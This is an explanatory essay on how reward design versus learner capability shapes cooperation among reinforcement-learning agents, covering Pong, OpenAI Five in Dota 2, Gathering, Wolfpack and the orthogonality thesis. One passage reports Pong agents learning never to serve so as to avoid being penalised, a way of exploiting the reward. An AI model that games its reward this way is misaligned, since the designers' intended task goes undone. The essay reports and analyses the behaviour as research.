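# How cooperation depends on incentives in multi-agent reinforcement learning without human data

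## The question and the terms it needs

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward. The agents may be paddles in a video game, figures collecting apples on a grid, or players of a card game that restricts what they can tell each other. In many experiments, the agents start from random behaviour and never see anything a person wrote or did. Some still end up sharing work or using signals their partners have learned to read. Others, trained by much the same methods, shoot at each other or ignore their partners.

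Agents may cooperate because cooperation earns them more reward. Cooperation may also depend on capability, if cooperating well is so difficult that only better learners manage it. These explanations are easy to confuse because an experiment in which teamwork appears usually has both a reward that favours teamwork and a network able to learn it. To separate incentive from capability, an experimenter has to hold one constant and vary the other.

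Incentive here means everything that makes a behaviour rewarding for an agent: its reward function, the rules of the game and the behaviour of its co-players. Capability is how well an agent can learn and carry out behaviour that earns reward. There is no direct measure of capability, so experimenters vary proxies such as the network's size, its memory or the amount of training.

### Why leave out human data

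Large language models are among the most capable agents, but they are difficult to use for this question because they learn from people. Their training text is full of people keeping promises and explaining why one ought to, and developers usually tune them further on human judgements of their answers. If a model then cooperates in a game, it is hard to tell whether it learned to cooperate from people or whether cooperation came with capability. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes how an intelligence made from a human template might inherit the template's motives and keep some of them after its abilities have grown far past human level. Bostrom had brain emulation in mind, and a language model is a much looser copy, but the experimenter's difficulty is the same.

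Studies of language models support this, though they don't show simple imitation of people either. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had open models play 100 rounds of a standard cooperation game and compared them with earlier data on people. In their "shuffled" condition, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time on average, while several models exceeded 80 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tendency in older models, except Llama 3, which exploited its opponents unless they always cooperated. In the widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Affonso attributes the differences to the developers' training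 pipelines and finds that capability benchmarks do not reveal them. All these models combine the effects of human text, later tuning and capability, and the influence of the text can't be removed.

Agents that learn only from artificial experience avoid this confusion. But even "without human data", people still design the environment and write the reward function, and a designer who hopes to see teamwork can easily reward it.

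### Learning from reward, alone and in company

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. It isn't told which action would have been right. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the return, the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A Markov decision process describes this set-up mathematically. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another, and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

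*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells as an example. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the agent gets the reward immediately with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it faces the same problem one step later. The value of the middle cell is therefore V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, or about 0.976. The value of the first cell is about 0.857.

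An agent that does not know the probabilities has to estimate such values from experience. In Q-learning it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries a random one because otherwise it might never learn how good the alternatives are. When there are too many states to keep the estimates in a table, a neural network approximates them instead.

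In a Markov game, several agents act at once in a shared environment. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. Each agent often sees only part of the state. The agents' rewards may be identical (a common-payoff game), exactly opposed (a zero-sum game), or neither (a general-sum game). Conflicts between private and shared interest arise in general-sum games.

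The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats its co-players as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained their agents this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They call it a kind of bounded rationality because no agent reasons about how another is learning. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating co-players as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed. Once they are learning too, the consequences of an action keep changing while the agent is trying to estimate them.

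This can spoil cooperation even when the agents' interests fully coincide. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents choose among three actions and share a single payoff. If both choose the first action they get 10, if both choose the second they get 6, and if both choose the third they get 4. Pairing the first with the second gives them −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While the partner is still acting at random, the first action averages (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, the second about −4.7, and the third about 1.3. So two independent learners settle on the third action and get 4 when they could have got 10. Neither could gain by cheating, so a poor joint result is not by itself evidence of conflicting incentives.

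In self-play, an agent's co-players are copies or earlier versions of itself. This requires no human opponents or recorded games, but it makes scores harder to interpret. Garrido-Merchán works out a zero-sum game in which the first agent earns 6.71 under a fixed pair of policies, but can guarantee itself at most 4.74 against an opponent making its best reply. The higher score depends on both policies in the pair, and an agent that does well with its own copies may do much worse with an unfamiliar co-player.

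### Greed, fear and three small games

A two-by-two table is enough to show why an agent might have reason not to cooperate. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays each of them R (for "reward") and mutual defection pays each P ("punishment"). If only one defects, the defector gets T ("temptation") and the cooperator S ("sucker"). In the formulation that Leibo and colleagues use, the game is a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

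- R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear"), or both.

The condition on 2R ensures that, in repeated play, two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024, *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*). If R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7, the condition would fail, and taking turns would bring each player an average of 3.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

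In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) define greed as the payoff difference T − R and fear as P − S, and say that neither term refers to feelings. The words are unfortunate ones to use about software, but in this sense they describe only the payoffs, whoever is playing. The values of greed and fear in the matrices that Leibo and colleagues print for the best-known dilemmas are as follows.

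| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gets 3p on average, and one who defects gets 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so a player who moves only once doesn't need to predict what the other will do.

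The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating has an expected reward of 4p and defecting has 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so cooperating has the higher expected reward when p is above one half. Each player prefers to cooperate with a partner who cooperates, and the only obstacle is doubt about whether the partner will.

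In chicken, two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Swerving counts as cooperating and has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p), again 2p + 1, while driving straight has an expected payoff of 4p. Defecting therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the other player is more likely than not to swerve. For a single round, Fatima and colleagues give the standard game-theoretic predictions: both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, one defects and the other cooperates in chicken, and either both cooperate or both defect in the stag hunt.

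Extra capability could therefore have different effects in the three games. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a better learner would just find defection sooner. In a stag hunt, an agent that could predict or reassure its partner might bring about cooperation without any change in the payoffs.

Repetition complicates this, because a move can then affect what the other player does next. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps how two reinforcement learners play the prisoner's dilemma at different values of the learning rate α and the discount factor γ. The map has regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, so changing these two settings can move the same pair of learners from one region to another. The discount factor arguably belongs with incentive, because it determines how much the agent weighs future retaliation,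 whereas the learning rate concerns how the agent learns. Even the smallest experiments therefore don't separate incentive from capability perfectly. Leibo and colleagues apply the same inequalities to learned policies in longer games, where cooperation is a course of behaviour rather than a single move.

### Behaviour, reward and motive

Fatima and colleagues describe cooperative behaviour as behaviour directed toward socially desirable outcomes. The word "directed" suggests a purpose, which is safer to leave out when describing artificial agents. Here, cooperation means behaviour that raises a group's joint return, whatever the agent's reason for it.

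A prosocial reward function is a formula, chosen by the designer, that counts other agents' outcomes as well as the agent's own. Suppose each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma from the table is its own payoff plus w times the other's. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w to each agent, mutual defection 1 + w, exploiting a cooperator 4, and being exploited 4w. Greed and fear both equal 1 − 3w. When w exceeds one third, both are negative, and an agent earns the most reward by cooperating whatever the other does. The underlying game has not changed, and a cooperator who meets a defector still receives a payoff of 0. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* treats chicken similarly. Its power-motivated agents still perceive a game of chicken, while its achievement-motivated agents perceive a transformed game in which caution is the dominant choice.

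The alternative is to change the game. With a fine of 2 on every defection, T falls to 2 and P to −1, so cooperating is again the best choice whatever the other agent does, although each agent still earns reward only for itself. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) uses a separate planning agent to give two learners extra rewards and punishments, up to a cap, in each of the three dilemmas.

A prosocial reward and a fine have the same kind of effect on the learning algorithm, because both change the number it receives. They differ when the agents' surroundings change. If the designer removes the fine and continues training, the agents are back in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Agents with a prosocial reward keep it in the next game unless someone rewrites it.

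An agent has a prosocial motive if it aims at others doing well as an end in itself. Cooperative behaviour doesn't establish such a motive, since a selfishly rewarded agent may cooperate because doing so increases its reward. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating if cooperation no longer served its purpose. A prosocial reward function doesn't establish the motive either, because the agent may not acquire the goal its designers reward.

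Armstrong's informal criterion is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. This suggests testing whether cooperation is a trained agent's goal by moving it into situations where helping no longer increases its reward and watching what it does. But a network whose weights no longer change may keep cooperating even when doing so lowers its reward, simply because no further training has corrected it.

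### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, formulated in 2012, also concerns the distinction between what an agent can do and what it aims at. It holds, roughly, that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which is broader than skill at earning reward in one game but of the same kind. Versions of the thesis differ greatly in strength.

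The most modest version is that such minds are possible. Armstrong defends a restricted form of it, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not cripplingly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom adds in a note that this would not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

A stronger version is that building such a mind involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with paperclips. If people could work out how to make a great many paperclips when paid to, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them, with no special twist or defect in its thinking. The claim is about what the agent's design requires, and Arbital expressly excludes the further claim that every architecture and every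 way of constructing agents suits every goal.

On the most ambitious reading, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in practice among the agents that people or evolution actually produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to something like this when it rejects an "absolute separation" of intelligence and values, arguing that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms. Armstrong does not claim that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His fallback thesis, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what an agent's final goals could be, is closer to the practical reading.

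These versions differ greatly in how useful they are to someone running experiments. The claim that such minds are possible predicts almost nothing about a given training run. A single capable agent with a peculiar goal would confirm it, but no number of capable, kindly agents could refute it, because a different design might always exist. The claim of no extra difficulty predicts a little more. If it is true, replacing one reward with another that is equally hard to earn should not make the agent less competent. Testing this would require an independent measure of "equally hard", and a failure in one architecture would be only weak evidence against a claim about designs in general.

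Only the claim of no correlation leads to a direct prediction. If experimenters vary capability while keeping the game and the reward fixed, the agents' goals should show no trend. However, the experiments record behaviour rather than goals. A larger network that defects more often may have acquired a different goal or found a better way to earn the same reward.

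## Pong and Dota 2: the same agents under different shares of reward

The simplest way to test whether incentives alone can produce cooperation is to change only the reward. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues did this in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (2017), using Pong, the early video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

### One number in Pong's reward table

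Each paddle has its own deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values from screen images. The network can move the paddle up, move it down, keep it still, or fire, which serves the ball. The two networks learn independently.

A player who lets the ball past gets −1. The player who scored gets ρ, which the experimenters set between −1 and 1.

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
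| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

With ρ = 1, this is ordinary Pong, a zero-sum game. With ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever either one misses the ball, so their best possible total is 0, which they get by never missing.

For values of ρ in between, a rally can be reduced to a crude choice between keeping the ball alive and trying to score. Suppose two players who both keep it alive can do so forever, a player who tries to score always beats one who doesn't, and two who both try are equally likely to win the point. In the earlier notation for social dilemmas, R = 0, S = −1, T = ρ and P = (ρ − 1)/2, so greed is ρ and fear is (ρ + 1)/2. When ρ is between 0 and 1, both are positive and the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Between −1 and 0, only fear is positive, as in the stag hunt. At −1, neither is positive and there is no dilemma.

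Tampuu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent should always try to score when ρ is 0 or more. When ρ is between −1 and 0, they argue, an endless rally is the best outcome, but agents that can't keep one going may do better by competing for the smaller penalty.

Each pair trained for 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps, then played ten test games, which were used to take three measurements. "Paddle-bounces" counts the hits before someone loses the ball. "Wall-bounces" counts how often the ball strikes the top or bottom wall per hit, and is high when players hit at sharp angles. "Serving time" is the number of frames before the ball is back in play. The rewards were rescaled so that their absolute values had the same sum for every ρ, because a difference in behaviour might otherwise have come from a weaker training signal.

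The averages below come from the preprint that Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) released under the same title.

| ρ | Paddle-bounces per point | Wall-bounces per paddle-bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
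| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies last about seven hits at the competitive end and about 655 at the cooperative end. The agents sustain the long rallies by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball horizontally between them. They still take occasional random actions, but at the edge a random move can displace a paddle in only one direction, after which it returns.

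The agents reach this pattern in some exchanges and not in others, so the spreads are about as large as the averages. The spreads measure variation between games played by the same trained networks, not how differently another pair trained under the same reward might play.

Rally length alone is a poor measure of cooperation. Fully competitive agents keep the ball going longer than agents with ρ = −0.5, because a competitor also has to return the ball to avoid losing the point. Wall-bounces distinguish the two better, since competitive agents keep hitting at angles, but the number of bounces doesn't rise steadily with ρ and is highest at ρ = 0.25.

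Rally length also changes abruptly, from about 6 hits at ρ = −0.5 to more than 400 at ρ = −0.75 in the preprint's figures. Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, a popular account by members of the research team, nevertheless describes the transition as smooth. In a stag hunt, a gradual change in incentive could cause such a jump. In the crude version above, keeping the ball alive is the better choice at ρ = −0.25 only if the other player does so with probability above 0.6. The threshold falls to one third at −0.5 and one seventh at −0.75. Two networks that begin by missing nearly every ball may therefore end up cooperating only when the threshold is very low. This is a guess about the mechanism, which the experiment doesn't test.

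If losing the ball is the only event that affects the reward, agents can also avoid the penalty by never serving. They learned to do this for every ρ of 0 or below, and play usually resumed only when a random action served the ball, after about 400 frames. According to Robohub, the cooperative agents learned this quickly, and long rallies developed because the experimenters forced the ball into play. Refusing to serve counts as cooperation in the sense used here because it raises the pair's joint return.

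The opponent also affected what agents learned. Under the same competitive reward, a network trained against another learner beat one trained against Pong's built-in algorithm by 21 points to 2 on average. Tampuu and colleagues ran this comparison only for competitive agents. Robohub's list of open questions includes how a cooperative agent would behave when paired with a competitive one.

### Team spirit in Dota 2

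Dota 2 is a far more complicated game than Pong. Two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls a hero that grows stronger by collecting gold and experience over a game of about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

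Five copies of one network control the team's heroes. They have identical weights but separate memories, and an extra input identifies each copy's hero. The network learned through self-play, with 80 per cent of its games against its current version and 20 per cent against older ones. Berner and colleagues used no recordings of human play, but they wrote fixed rules for buying items and used statistics from human games when randomising the purchases. People who knew the game also chose which events to reward or penalise. For instance, a hero gets 0.006 for each unit of gold it gains and −1 for dying, while a win gives 5 to every hero on the team.

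A weight called team spirit, τ, determines how far the heroes share what they earn. If xᵢ is hero i's own reward and x̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

rᵢ = (1 − τ) xᵢ + τ x̄

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, while its teammates earn nothing, so the team's average is 0.6. The rewards each hero receives are shown below. They leave out two further adjustments, which subtract the enemy team's average reward and shrink most rewards as the game goes on.

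| τ | Hero that gained the gold | Each teammate | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.48 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 |

The team's total is the same in every row, so τ changes only how the reward is divided. This matters when a hero can help its teammates at its own expense. If the hero loses c and its teammates together gain b, the hero's final reward rises only when b/c is greater than (5 − 4τ)/τ. At τ = 0.3, the teammates must gain almost 13 times what the hero loses. At 0.8, they must gain more than 2.25 times as much, and at 1, any gain larger than the loss is enough.

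These thresholds count only immediate rewards. The heroes have some common interest at every setting of τ because the reward for winning goes to the whole team. Even at τ = 0, a hero may earn more in the long run by accepting an immediate loss that makes victory more likely.

Full sharing fits the aim of winning as a team, but a hero who stands idle while a teammate gains gold then receives the same reward as the teammate. This makes it hard for the learning algorithm to work out which actions helped. Berner and colleagues found that a low τ early in training gave clearer feedback while the heroes were learning to fight individually. They raised it from 0.3 to 1 over the main run. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version of the system (2018) gives the range as 0 to 1.

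Berner and colleagues trained separate runs with different values of τ, and the results support a low setting at the start. They measured progress with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player scores 0 and a player about 8.3 points ahead of an opponent wins roughly 80 per cent of games. The run with τ = 0 was the fastest to reach ratings up to about 125, but the run with τ = 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later, but the experiment covered only early training. They also measured how quickly teams learned to win, not how often heroes helped one another.

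Their second full training run, Rerun, complicates the case for full sharing. They trained it from scratch in the final version of the game, starting at τ = 0.3 and raising it to 0.8 from the thirteenth day. By the time they stopped, before a planned increase to 1, Rerun was winning more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Strong team play evidently did not require full sharing, although the two runs differed in too many ways to show that 0.8 is better than 1.

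The lower setting may have caused one problem. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where an ally or enemy can pick it up. When agents in Rerun began using it, their skill declined, which had not happened in the main run. Berner and colleagues suspect the main run avoided this decline because they introduced the item there only after τ reached 1. They hypothesize that the item made rewards more variable and so harder to predict.

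They also tried choosing τ at random from four values in each game and letting the network observe it, hoping to produce both selfish and selfless play. They soon dropped this because it didn't seem to help. It's a pity, since a single network trained under all four values would have allowed a direct comparison of its behaviour at each.

### Other explanations for the teamwork

A professional commentator, Blitz, told OpenAI that playing against the system felt like facing "five selfless players". The reward function is one possible cause, but not the only one. Irpan (2018) was at first surprised that a single number could be enough to encourage teamwork, then pointed out that each agent's input covers every unit its team can see, including its teammates and their condition. The final network also pooled part of the processed input across the five copies. All five heroes run the same network,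 so they are likely to respond to a situation in compatible ways.

Skill is another possible explanation. As training went on, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, with the others leaving gold for them. A higher τ would encourage this, but so might a better understanding of what wins games, and both were increasing over the same run.

In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained a team whose only reward was the result of the game, which is the same for all five heroes. The team learned much more slowly than with detailed rewards for gold, kills and buildings, but it reached a rating of 155, well above the 100 of a hand-coded opponent. It also learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game, so coordinated fighting didn't depend on the detailed rewards.

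Self-play may be the clearest evidence in Dota 2 that cooperation depends on incentives. In most training games, the same network, with the same weights, controls all ten heroes. Each copy works with four others and attacks the remaining five. The copies are equally capable, so a difference in capability can't explain whom each one helps and whom it attacks. They differ in whose success raises their reward and whose lowers it.

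However, cooperation is easy in one respect when ρ = −1 in Pong or τ = 1 in Dota 2. All members of the pair or team receive identical rewards, so no agent ever has to accept less reward for the sake of the others. The same is true of the teams in OpenAI's later hide-and-seek experiments. When ρ was between 0 and 1 in Pong, scoring earned an agent reward but lowered the pair's total, and the agents played to score. Sharing rewards removed this conflict, as prosocial rewards are meant to do in harder social dilemmas, so these experiments can't show whether agents would cooperate while the conflict remained.

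Neither study varied capability independently of the reward. The closest evidence comes from the course of training in Pong. As agents practised, rallies grew longer under both the competitive and the cooperative reward, but angled shots remained common under the competitive reward and almost disappeared under the cooperative one. More training made the agents better at whatever their reward favoured. Tampuu and colleagues nevertheless suggest in the preprint that agents with more accurate value estimates might cooperate at higher values of ρ, where the incentive to cooperate is weaker. They did not test whether capability has this effect under a fixed reward.

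## Gathering and Wolfpack: what payoffs and network size do to cooperation

In Pong and Dota 2, cooperation was strongest when agents shared their rewards. Leibo and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own results, in two games where private and joint interests can conflict. In Gathering, two agents collect apples from the same patch, and in Wolfpack they hunt the same prey. In some runs, the researchers changed the payoffs. In others, they kept the game and rewards the same and changed the size of the agents' neural networks, which directly tests whether capability affects cooperation.

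### When a whole policy counts as cooperating

Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperation" and "defection" to policies, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is neither in a game that lasts a thousand steps. The experimenter picks a measurable feature of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, and policies above the upper one count as defecting. Policies in between have no label, because cooperativeness in such games is usually a matter of degree.

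Let πC be a policy from the cooperating set and πD one from the defecting set. The four payoffs of a matrix game then become the first player's expected discounted returns from a starting state s:

- R(s), when both players use πC
- P(s), when both use πD
- S(s), when the first uses πC and the second πD
- T(s), when the first uses πD and the second πC

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game with separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies, in which these four returns satisfy the matrix-game inequalities for at least some starting states.

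Nobody can calculate such returns by hand for policies stored in neural networks. Leibo and colleagues estimate them by having trained agents play each other:

1. Train agents in some settings that produce peaceful behaviour and in others that produce aggressive behaviour.
2. Draw one peaceful and one aggressive policy for each player.
3. In the setting under study, play an episode with each of the four combinations.
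4. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. Repeat with new draws until the averages settle.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix. Suppose the procedure gave these average numbers of apples per agent in two versions of Gathering (the figures are invented):

| Setting | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples | 50 | 30 | 15 | 65 | 15 | 15 |
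| Plentiful apples | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 | −5 | −5 |

With scarce apples, R is greater than both P and S, and 2R (100) is greater than T + S (80). Greed and fear are both positive, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With plentiful apples, the conditions on R still hold, but greed and fear are negative because attacking only wastes time, so there is no dilemma.

The payoff matrix describes the choice an agent would face if it could pick between already trained policies. An agent in training has to learn how to carry out a behaviour while also learning whether that behaviour increases its reward. Two games can therefore have the same payoff matrix but differ in which behaviour is easier to learn.

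### Gathering: apples and a beam

Each agent in Gathering sees a window of the grid 21 squares wide and 16 deep. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a set number of frames. Two hits from the beam remove a rival from the game for a set number of frames. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is gone.

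Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps each. They measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

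A rough calculation shows why the apple growth rate and the length of removal both matter. Suppose apples are so scarce that two agents split everything that grows evenly. An agent that spends k steps aiming and firing gives up its half during those steps, then collects the rival's half as well as its own while the rival is away. If early and late apples count equally, attacking increases the agent's total when the removal lasts longer than k steps. If apples grow faster than two agents can collect them, the attacker gains nothing from the rival's absence.

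Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to collect all the apples alone. Fear is positive because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

### Wolfpack: hunting alone or together

In Wolfpack, two learning agents, the wolves, chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. The reward is larger when both wolves are within this radius than when only one is. The larger reward represents the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one, though the game doesn't include scavengers.

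Leibo and colleagues measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The score is 0 if the wolves are always together and 1 if they always hunt alone. Raising the bonus for a joint capture or widening the capture radius brought the wolves together more often. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In some runs they found each other and then went after the prey together, and in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

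The effect of the bonus is easier to interpret than the effect of the radius. With a wider radius, two wolves that ignore each other will more often both be inside it when one makes a capture, so some of the measured increase could occur without any change in how the wolves hunt. The bonus doesn't have this problem because it changes the reward for a joint capture but not which captures count as joint.

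Wolfpack's empirical payoff matrices included the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, depending on the bonus and the radius. Gathering and Wolfpack can therefore both present agents with a prisoner's dilemma, and they would then look the same in an analysis based only on the matrix.

### Changing the agents and keeping the game

In the third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied three properties of the agents: the number of hidden units in the network, the discount factor, and the size of the store of past experience the network learns from. They repeated each comparison at several levels of apple scarcity or group bonus.

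| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Greater weight on later rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |

Their explanation for the network-size result is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to carry out. To hit a rival in Gathering, an agent has to respond to the rival's position and line up the beam, but it can collect apples while almost ignoring the rival. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without considering its partner, but joint hunting requires the two to arrive together. The harder behaviour is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack, so a larger network has opposite effects on cooperation in the two games. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), a summary by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues for DeepMind's website, reports that agents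 with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering however scarce the apples were.

The discount factor result reflects incentive more than capability. In Gathering, an attacker gives up apples immediately and gains extra ones later. If aiming and firing takes ten steps in the crude calculation above, then with a discount factor of 0.99, attacking is worthwhile when the rival is gone for at least 12 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is never worthwhile, however long the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason in words, and add that when apples were very plentiful, even agents that weighed the future heavily did not learn to attack.

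The Wolfpack result is more puzzling, and the paper offers no such explanation for it. Agents that gave later rewards more weight hunted alone more often. One might expect the opposite, because a wolf that waits for its partner delays its reward.

Giving more weight to future rewards can also make reinforcement learners more cooperative. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse a game in which an agent can give its partner a benefit at a cost c to itself. The benefit is b₁ while the environment is in good condition and a smaller b₂ while it is degraded. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and joint cooperation restores it. They prove that steady cooperation is stable for Q-learners when the discount factor γ is greater than c/(b₁ − b₂). If c is 1 and the benefits are 4 and 2, γ has to exceed one half, because defecting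 saves 1 now but loses 2 in the next round. In Gathering, by contrast, the delayed reward goes to the attacker. The effect of a longer horizon on cooperation thus depends on which behaviour is rewarded later.

The store of experience held either 100,000 or a million steps, roughly the last 100 or 1,000 episodes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store gives an agent more experience of its co-player's policy. In Gathering, this helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack it helps the wolves learn to coordinate. A larger store also holds older experience, from when the co-player behaved differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this older experience from the benefit of having more experience overall.

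Geng and colleagues report a result that seems opposite but doesn't conflict with this one, because they use "batch" for a different quantity, the set of interactions averaged in a single update. In a one-shot stag hunt, learners that started out defecting switched to cooperation faster with smaller batches. A small batch makes learning noisier, and noise can knock a pair of agents out of mutual defection.

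### What the network-size result can support

The comparison varies network size while keeping the payoffs fixed, which avoids a problem with the Pong and Dota 2 experiments, where the agents grew more skilled only as training went on. The result is good evidence against any general rule that more capable learners cooperate more, or that they cooperate less. What it implies about the agents' goals is a separate question.

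The explanation is less certain than the result. Leibo and colleagues inferred how difficult each behaviour was from what it involves, but did not measure it. Their account is plausible, but a similar one could have explained the opposite result. As they point out, collecting apples efficiently also takes some coordination, since two agents may head for the same apple. One could test the account by widening the beam in Gathering until aiming is trivial. If the account is right, the larger network should then lose most of its extra aggressiveness.

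Two network sizes also can't establish a trend, and the default network had only two hidden layers of 32 units. If small networks defect less in Gathering because they can't aim well, then all networks above some size should aim well enough, and making them larger might not increase defection any further. It might also reduce defection, for instance if much larger networks found ways to share the apples that smaller ones could not represent.

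Network size can affect how consistent the results are as well as their average. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compares networks of 64 and 128 units in another social dilemma, and uses the larger size because the smaller networks' cooperation rates had much wider confidence intervals. A difference between two sizes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much repeated runs vary.

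The type of learner matters too. Each agent in Gathering and Wolfpack was an independent Q-learner whose network chose each action from the current view, with no record of who had attacked whom. It therefore couldn't retaliate for earlier attacks or build a reputation, however many hidden units it had. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only cooperation "by habit". A larger network in their experiment was better at steering and aiming, but it may have been no better at anticipating how a co-player would respond next time, an ability that could affect cooperation differently.

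Beam use is also an imperfect measure of aggression. It records how often an agent fires, whether or not it hits anything, so an agent that keeps firing at empty squares scores as more aggressive than one that removes its rival with two well-aimed shots. Nor does firing always meet the inequalities' definition of defection, because some settings of the game were not dilemmas.

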